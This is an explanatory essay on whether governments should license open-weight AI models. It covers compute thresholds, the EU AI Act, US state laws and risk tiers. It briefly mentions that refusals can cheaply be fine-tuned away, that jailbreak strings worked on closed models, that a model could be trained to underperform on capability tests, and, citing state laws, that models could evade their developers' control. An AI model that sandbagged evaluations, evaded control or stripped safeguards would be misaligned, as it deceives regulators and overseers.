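# Proportionate licensing of open-weight AI models and the role of outside experts

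## Open models, licences and the test of proportionality

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour releasing their most advanced models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to keep theirs closed. Since 2023 some lawmakers and researchers have proposed that developers of the most capable models should need government permission before release, much as drug makers do before they sell a new medicine. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the wider dispute as one about who controls AI, who benefits from it and who is responsible when it fails. For a licensing regime, the central question is whether each burden is proportionate to a risk that it would actually reduce.

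### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and some code for combining them. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs its task well, and this is the expensive part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing for a leading model at the time cost between $10 million and $100 million. The resulting file was usually smaller than 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

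A developer can share or withhold the other components separately. These include the architecture (the code that lays out the model's layers and connections), the training code, the training data and the inference code that runs the finished model. Proposals to regulate release concentrate on weights because anyone who has the weights and the architecture can fairly easily write inference code, or have a chatbot write it, and run the model. Without the weights, even someone with all the code must pay to train the model again.

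"Open-source" is an older and stricter term than "open-weight". A 1998 definition for software sets ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination against particular users or fields. Many downloadable models do not meet them. Llama 2 was described by Meta as open-source, but Meta's terms barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and barred everyone from using its outputs to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, criticised the label as misleading. A model can also be open-weight while its training data stays secret. Much of the writing from 2023, including the paper by Seger and colleagues, uses "open-source" loosely for any model with public weights, so most of the early arguments about open-source AI are about open-weight models.

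### Two kinds of permission

The conditions Meta attached to Llama 2 are a licence in the everyday legal sense, because the owner of something permits others to use it on certain terms. "Release terms" is a better name for them, since they are private agreements between developer and user and have little in common with a government licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists common examples: limits on commercial use, acceptable-use rules, caps on volume, branding requirements and bans on using the model to build a competitor. Seger and colleagues doubt that such terms do much for safety, since a developer can hardly trace breaches once anybody can download the model, and a contract will not deter a person planning serious harm.

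A government licence places requirements on the developer before a model is released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a licence to deploy a new model widely, which a developer would obtain by showing that it complies with a set of safety standards and keep only while it continued to comply. The government could license each release or the company. The paper also discusses requiring a licence to develop a model at all, because thieves could steal a model, or insiders could leak it, before any official release. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but a week later they were on the public internet, and a licence that covered only public release would not have addressed this.

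### What changes when weights are public

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so a developer that discovers a serious fault can repair the model or switch it off for everybody. Once the weights are published, no one can recall the copies. The developer can issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and people who exploit the fault have a reason to keep the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

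The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its use. A hosting company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. If a customer wants to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), the company can inspect those examples first. A person who runs the weights on a private machine can use and fine-tune the model unobserved. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of this year's international scientific assessment of AI safety, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

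Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Some safeguards are filters added around the model. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. Removing those takes fine-tuning and some technical skill, but the studies that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews found it cheap. Giving a model a dangerous ability that it never had is harder, as Seger and colleagues point out, because it requires suitable data as well as computing power. Still, a safety test of the released model does not guarantee that altered versions will be safe.

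Closed models have similar weaknesses. Researchers have stripped the protections from one closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Others used open models to find strings of characters that also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. But the developer of a closed model can usually respond to such a discovery. For most products, the alternative to asking permission first is to sell first and correct mistakes later, but mistakes are much harder to correct once a model's weights are published. This seems to be the best argument for a licence, and it applies only where the mistake could be grave.

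### What open release provides

The benefits are as concrete as the risks. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones, and that some are small enough to run on a personal device. A small firm can adapt one to its own work and sell the result without paying a larger rival for access to a model. Advocates of openness fear that restrictions would leave a handful of companies in control of the technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four groups of benefits: the diffusion of power beyond a few countries and laboratories, outside scrutiny, research, and wider adoption and innovation.

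Privacy matters most to users who are not free to send their data to a supplier. A hospital, for example, could run a downloaded model on its own computers without patient records leaving the building. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* gives examples from legal practice, where lawyers handle classified or privileged documents and may need an audit trail to show a court. It also gives the example of security specialists who have permission to attack a client's systems but find that commercial AI services regularly refuse to help, even with written authorisation. However, an organisation that hosts its own model takes over the work of securing and monitoring it.

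Researchers with a copy of a model's weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas a hosted service may change or withdraw the model they used. To learn why a model behaves as it does, they may also need the training data.

Independence from suppliers became a more practical concern in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported. A business running downloaded weights would have been able to keep using its model. It may still depend on a developer for the next version, and that developer is now often in China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI.

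Seger and colleagues argue that developers can provide part of this value in less risky ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access to a closed model, though they concede that such arrangements have shortcomings. The argument is stronger for some benefits than for others. A university might do good research through a supervised connection to a company's servers, but supervised access cannot give users privacy or independence from the supplier.

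### Suitability, necessity and balance

European law has a settled test for whether a restriction goes too far. The best-known wording comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), which concerned a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, that lawmakers must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. It had applied nearly the same test to financial charges on businesses in a 1989 judgment, quoted in *Principle of Proportionality* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts, divides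 the test into three steps, which can be applied to open models as follows.

- **Suitability.** The measure must be capable of achieving its aim. A licence for an open model is suitable only if withholding the weights would keep a dangerous ability from people who could not easily get it elsewhere.
- **Necessity.** No less restrictive measure may be available that would do the job. A licence is necessary only if lighter rules, such as compulsory testing before release, would leave a serious risk in place.
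- **Balance**, or proportionality in the narrow sense. The benefit of achieving the aim must exceed the harm that the measure causes. A licence passes only if the damage it prevents outweighs what users and developers lose when weights come out late or never.

The Court often leaves out the balance step unless one of the parties argues it. That would be a serious omission for open models, because so much of the burden falls on researchers, small firms and hospitals that are not applicants but would have used the model.

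Suitability is harder to satisfy than it looks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the international assessment mentioned above, suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, a figure Hedlin cites. If a comparable model is already available to download, refusing a licence to the next developer prevents very little. Otherwise, a refusal may delay access by some months, which has some value if defenders use the time.

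The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which governs services such as those of builders or estate agents, also has a rule about permits. A member state may demand prior authorisation only if the scheme does not discriminate, serves an overriding public interest and pursues an aim that no less restrictive measure can achieve. The directive's main example is a case where "a posteriori inspection would take place too late to be genuinely effective." The directive does not cover model weights, but the analogy is close because copies of a published model cannot be recovered. A recital gives a slightly different reason for permits, which is that inspectors may be unable to find defects afterwards. That reason fits open models poorly, since outsiders can study a published model in great detail and may well find faults that its developer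 missed.

### A ladder of instruments

The necessity step requires comparing licensing with lighter measures, and governments have several. The table ranks them by how much of the release decision they take from the developer.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the government can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report information about the model and its risks | Read what the developer provides |
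| Registration | Enter the company or the model on an official register | Know who is building what |
| Notification | Tell a public body about a planned release | Ask questions and prepare defences |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model, or let an outside body test it, and report the results | See how dangerous the model appears to be |
| Licence | Wait for permission | Refuse, or set conditions |
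| Ban | Keep the weights private | Nothing, since the law has already decided |

Actual bills combine these measures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft of the Great American AI Act that two members of Congress released in 2026 includes transparency duties, safety incident reporting and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' work. The ranking also does not always match the burden on developers. A licence that an agency grants within a week could burden a developer less than a testing duty that takes six months.

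The biggest step is from mandatory testing to a licence. Under mandatory testing or anything lighter, a developer that has met its obligations may publish, and officials need some other power to stop it. Under a licence, the developer cannot publish until officials approve, so a slow or understaffed agency blocks releases without ever deciding to. The services directive addresses this by requiring a decision within a fixed period, after which the agency's silence normally counts as consent, with exceptions for overriding public interests. Applied to model weights, the normal rule would make the licence close to notification with a waiting period. It would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency missed its deadline, and no one could reverse that release.

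Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar progression from voluntary certification to required disclosure, then to a supervisory authority that can fine companies, and finally to licensing. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate. They compare it with the permits governments already require for aviation, power generation, drug manufacture and banking. The comparison is weaker for open weights than for hosted models. A supervisor can stop a bank from trading by revoking its licence, but revoking the licence for a published model leaves every existing copy running. A licence for open weights therefore has nearly all its effect when it is first granted or refused, which makes the quality of the tests behind that decision more important.

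### From the 2023 proposals to the present dispute

The licensing idea took its current form in 2023. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues appeared that July, with contributors from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought that licensing that year's systems could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks, and they warned that premature rules might become fixed before regulators understood the technology. They also wanted governments to consider subsidising smaller developers, so that compliance costs would not keep newcomers out.

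U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further. Their framework, dated 7 September 2023 in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. The framework named GPT-4 as an example of a model it covered, so it would have applied to systems that Anderljung and colleagues considered too weak to justify licensing. It had no separate provision for open weights, and Congress never enacted it.

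Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits to most software and AI, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They recommended gradual release, risk assessments that consider how people might alter a model after release, and government enforcement where the stakes are high enough. Licensing was one of the options they listed, along with liability and fines.

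In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act later. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* also set out the case for restrictions, including official approval before release. Supporters argued that limits could make biological weapons harder to obtain, particularly where developers had trained a model on biological data, and could keep rival countries from building on American work. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration then turned to winning the AI race with China and removing regulation it considered burdensome. In May 2025 the Commerce Department began to withdraw export controls that covered some model weights, according to a forum post, *The Open Weight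 Paradox*.

By the summer of 2026, the government and American technology companies were again deep in debate over whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models at all, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. The Center for American Progress reports that the government had started to clear some closed models before launch, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A pending Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would write a full licensing regime into law, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, even though they are the only kind that nobody can withdraw, and MacCarthy (2026) objects to that gap in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

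Few of those involved defend either extreme. Anthropic and Nvidia, which usually disagree about openness, both came out against blanket bans in July (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, basing each decision on concrete, testable safety criteria and deferring publication of models that do not meet them. Hedlin would rather have the government pay American developers to build safer open models, and believes a US ban would give the worldwide market to China without making the models in circulation any less dangerous.

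## Which models would need a licence

A licensing law needs a trigger, a test that decides which models it covers. If lawmakers set the trigger too low, universities and small firms will have to ask permission to publish harmless models, but a dangerous model can come out before any official has looked at it if the trigger is too high. Officials must be able to apply the test before release, and developers will want to know whether their model needs a licence before they pay for training.

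Legislators have mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them use it. The other possible criteria are measured capability, closeness to the current frontier, the size of the developer and the number of users.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can work out its training compute from its own records. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips and weeks gives the total. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from two figures that many developers publish:

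**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token of training text, the model performs two operations with each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The count includes only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token.

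DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A European Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The spokesperson also said that the threshold should change over time.

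The company's 2026 flagship, V4-Pro, is closer to the European line. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger model in the series, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the line. But the formula covers only pre-training, the long first phase, and a recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% in 2024, though they knew of one large model where it added 14%. If these steps added more than about 3% to V4-Pro's total, it would be over the line. They may well have done so, because DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The formula is also too rough to settle a difference of 3%, so an outsider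 cannot tell whether this model is covered.

The table applies the same formula to other open-weight models, with figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
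| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | up to 4.3 × 10^24 | up to 43% |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is probably above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than its predecessor used. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models published in November, has fewer than 24 billion active parameters and would need about 71 trillion tokens.

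### Why a fixed line weakens

Distillation is one way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while using less than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but if the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know the figure. The AI safety bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

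*Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier ability below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an already trained model, or use unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs. Open weights make the first three easier because anyone can start from another company's finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds "imprecise" but still useful for identifying models that deserve attention.

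Better algorithms weaken the compute threshold even when no one tries to evade it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years. At the fastest, it would take less than 2 × 10^23 after one year. For example, by DeepSeek's own evaluation, the base version of V4.1-Flash matches that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although the formula gives it less than half the compute.

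These gains may not benefit all developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly at large scale, so frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient while small ones have gained far less. If so, a fixed threshold would miss more and more models from experienced, well-funded laboratories before it missed many from start-ups. That would make the problem somewhat easier for a regulator with few staff, but the laboratories that publish the most capable open weights are mostly well funded.

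A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then have far more models to deal with, and the number is already growing as computing becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 165, and about 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers or raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe the same dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because equally dangerous models need less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers would be covered.

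The last difficulty is that a model can become more capable after release. Many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so users can improve the results by using more computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could bring a model below the threshold up to the level of those above it. An old model given 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to make good use of most of it, but smaller increases work. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer, although it took about a quarter of the training compute. V4-Flash still does worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require acting over many steps.

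Also counting the computation used to run a model toward the trigger would not solve this, because that amount depends on how people use the model. The developer of a hosted model can cap how much each customer gets, but users of an open-weight model decide for themselves, so a licensing office would have to guess in advance how much they would use.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure despite these problems. They argue that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and that developers cannot easily cut compute without making a model worse. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can confirm the amount used without seeing the model's design. Compute also gives an indication of whether a developer can pay for compliance. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions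 about rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

They accept that compute is an imperfect indicator of risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with ability, which in turn correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs. In general, they argue that crude measures should lead to light, provisional duties, while burdensome or final duties should depend on more accurate measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

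Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute should have even this role. Hooker points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and training methods can make up for size. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did clearly worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The models differ less in compute than in size because Llama was trained on far more text, but Falcon still took roughly five times the compute by the formula above. Hooker adds that some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, already occur in much smaller models, and that vague rules about what to count encourage companies to manipulate the total.

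Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, together with a risk index that combines several measures. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misreads the thresholds' purpose, because existing laws mostly use them to decide which developers must report and test.

That defence works less well for a licence, because a developer wrongly included by the compute threshold would have to wait for a decision. Wrongly exempting a model is also worse when its weights are open, because they can't be recalled after release. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must submit figures and test results. It is a weak basis for delaying a release, and falling below it should not guarantee that a model avoids all scrutiny.

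### Capability and the frontier

Measured capability is closer to what a licensing office cares about. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and a model that reaches a set level of success needs a licence. Heim and Koessler rate this as a better guide to risk than compute, but harder to measure and easier to cheat. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the score. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a different prompt or further training might bring it out. A company could also choose tests that make its model look less risky, or train the model to do badly on purpose.

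Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so a developer could spend tens of millions of dollars before learning that it needs a licence. And if only testing can show which models are dangerous, the law still has to specify which models developers must test. So capability tends to work best as a second step, after a criterion that is easier to check has reduced the number of candidates.

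A trigger could instead follow the frontier, meaning the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would produce a much steadier workload, with around 14 to 16 new models a year. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. The developer of an open model could also fall in or out of the regime because of a competitor's actions. If the largest run reached 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would move to 10^26, and every model in the table above would fall below it.

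If closeness to the frontier is measured by ability instead of compute, the result depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as level with the closed frontier on standard agent tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap between open and closed models in hacking shrank this year. Yet *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts Kimi K3 well behind the closed frontier at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on known flaws. The best earlier open model scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored far higher than either. In a longer exercise, Kimi K3 completed the whole scenario in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so customers of those models would not normally have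 had the same ability.

The more basic weakness is that a model does not become less dangerous when the frontier advances. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear. An Illinois General Assembly bill, separate from the law the state enacted, states in its findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. It is more useful to compare an open-weight model with the best open models than with the best closed ones, since it can trail the best closed systems by months and still be the most dangerous model a criminal can run in private.

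### Company size and number of users

Officials can check a company's revenue from its accounts at almost no cost, and a revenue test spares small developers. But revenue is a better guide to who can afford the paperwork than to what a model can do. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than a sixth of $500 million, the revenue threshold that American states have chosen. A well-funded start-up with few sales could pay for such a run and still fall below the threshold. Subsidiaries are easier to deal with, since the law can count the whole group's revenue. Foreign private companies may not publish accounts, which would make their revenue harder to check.

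A revenue test alone therefore seems unsuitable for deciding which models need a licence, although it can help to scale fees or documentation requirements.

The number of users measures how many people a fault would affect. Under European law, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society. The AI Act lists a model's reach among the criteria for systemic risk, and presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the market. A hosted service's users are easy to count, but only after launch. Nobody knows how many users an open-weight model has, even after release, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with thousands of customers. User numbers track accidents and everyday misuse fairly well, but they are a poor measure of the risk of an attack with a biological weapon,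 which might need only one user.

### The European rules for open models

The AI Act combines several of these triggers. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines relative to the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using other criteria, including capability and reach, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore come under the rules even if its training compute turned out to be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

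The Act gives open models two exemptions. One, Article 2(12), covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, if they are released on free and open-source terms. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to special transparency duties, such as chatbots. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, criticises the Act for not defining open-source systems precisely, which rewards products that are only partly open, and considers the relief very limited in practice.

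Article 53 contains the exemption for models themselves. A developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on its model if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under terms that let anybody use, modify and share the model. Such a developer also does not need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 filled part of the gap that Kazeeva describes. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if its terms forbid commercial use or restrict users above a certain size, so Llama 2's ban on very large companies would disqualify it.

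Open models lose this relief once they pose systemic risk. Their developers must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, as developers of closed models must. Protection against theft makes little sense once the weights are public, but it matters during training.

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. It can publish the weights without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal, but those powers are of little use against copies on private computers. Europe therefore has notification and mandatory testing, and uses the compute threshold to decide who is covered.

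The 2026 amendments have not changed this. Kazeeva notes that the "digital omnibus", which EU institutions agreed on in May, moved many of the Act's deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The delays mainly concern high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

Open weights also raise the question of when someone who alters a model becomes responsible for it. Epoch AI described early discussions in which the answer depended on whether the change significantly altered the model's risk. The Commission's guidelines use compute instead. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP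 for others.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a third of the training compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole training of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The rule protects the thousands of small firms and researchers who adapt open models, and for them it is clearly proportionate. But a person who removes a model's refusals does not become its provider either, because doing so takes very little compute. A licensing law that borrowed the rule would have to address such changes through its testing requirements for the original model.

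### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue test (KPMG, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists when the Illinois duties begin.

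| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developer with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Explicit exclusions | None for universities | Accredited universities doing academic research, and the state's Empire AI consortium | None for universities |
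| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The main duty is to publish a safety framework that explains how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach. None of the three states makes developers wait for permission or has a separate trigger for open weights.

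New York came closest to a rule on release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later negotiations brought the law into line with California's and removed both the ban and a requirement for independent audits. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to heavy influence from industry. Illinois then adopted its own audit requirement.

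California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the same figures. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's amended law and the Illinois law follow this definition closely. NYU Stern summarises the Illinois version as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from control.

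Under an exception in the California law, a developer need not count information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes). This is a partial test of marginal risk, because a developer can cite a textbook or a website to show that its model adds nothing new, but not an open-weight model that anyone can download.

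These definitions describe the harm that a covered company must plan for, but coverage itself depends on training compute. A model with a proven ability to help with weapons stays outside all three laws if its training took 5 × 10^25 operations, while a harmless model trained with twice that amount is covered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took about a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed some 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, ten times as many as Kimi K2 used. If Congress required a licence at the states' threshold, the requirement would cover the largest closed models, which their developers can still switch off, and miss most of the open-weight models for which developers have published figures.

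## How risk tiers can be set

Officials can use training compute to choose which models to examine, but not to decide what to do about them. One model above the compute threshold may be harmless, while another may be able to help a beginner make a virus. In a regime with risk tiers, officials test each covered model, estimate how much danger its release would add, and put it in a tier whose duties fit that danger. To do this, they have to decide what to measure and what to compare it with.

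### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as solving a certain share of expert hacking tasks. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

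Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Two thresholds like these can produce three tiers. In the middle tier, which many industries have, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This rule is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics say it is vague and discourages innovation.

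AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established standards, which start from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but seldom asked how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack other things they need or defences may stop them. Companies may also tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another without noticing.

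Risk thresholds let regulators compare hacking and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths. They also commit everyone to a limit before the test results come in, when a company has less reason to argue that its own risk is acceptable. However, the risk estimates are poor because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because companies understand their models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Licence applicants would also have a strong incentive to produce low estimates.

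Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by capability. That seems right for a licence, because a licensing office can repeat a disputed capability test but has no comparable way to settle whether the probability of harm is 0.1% or 0.3%.

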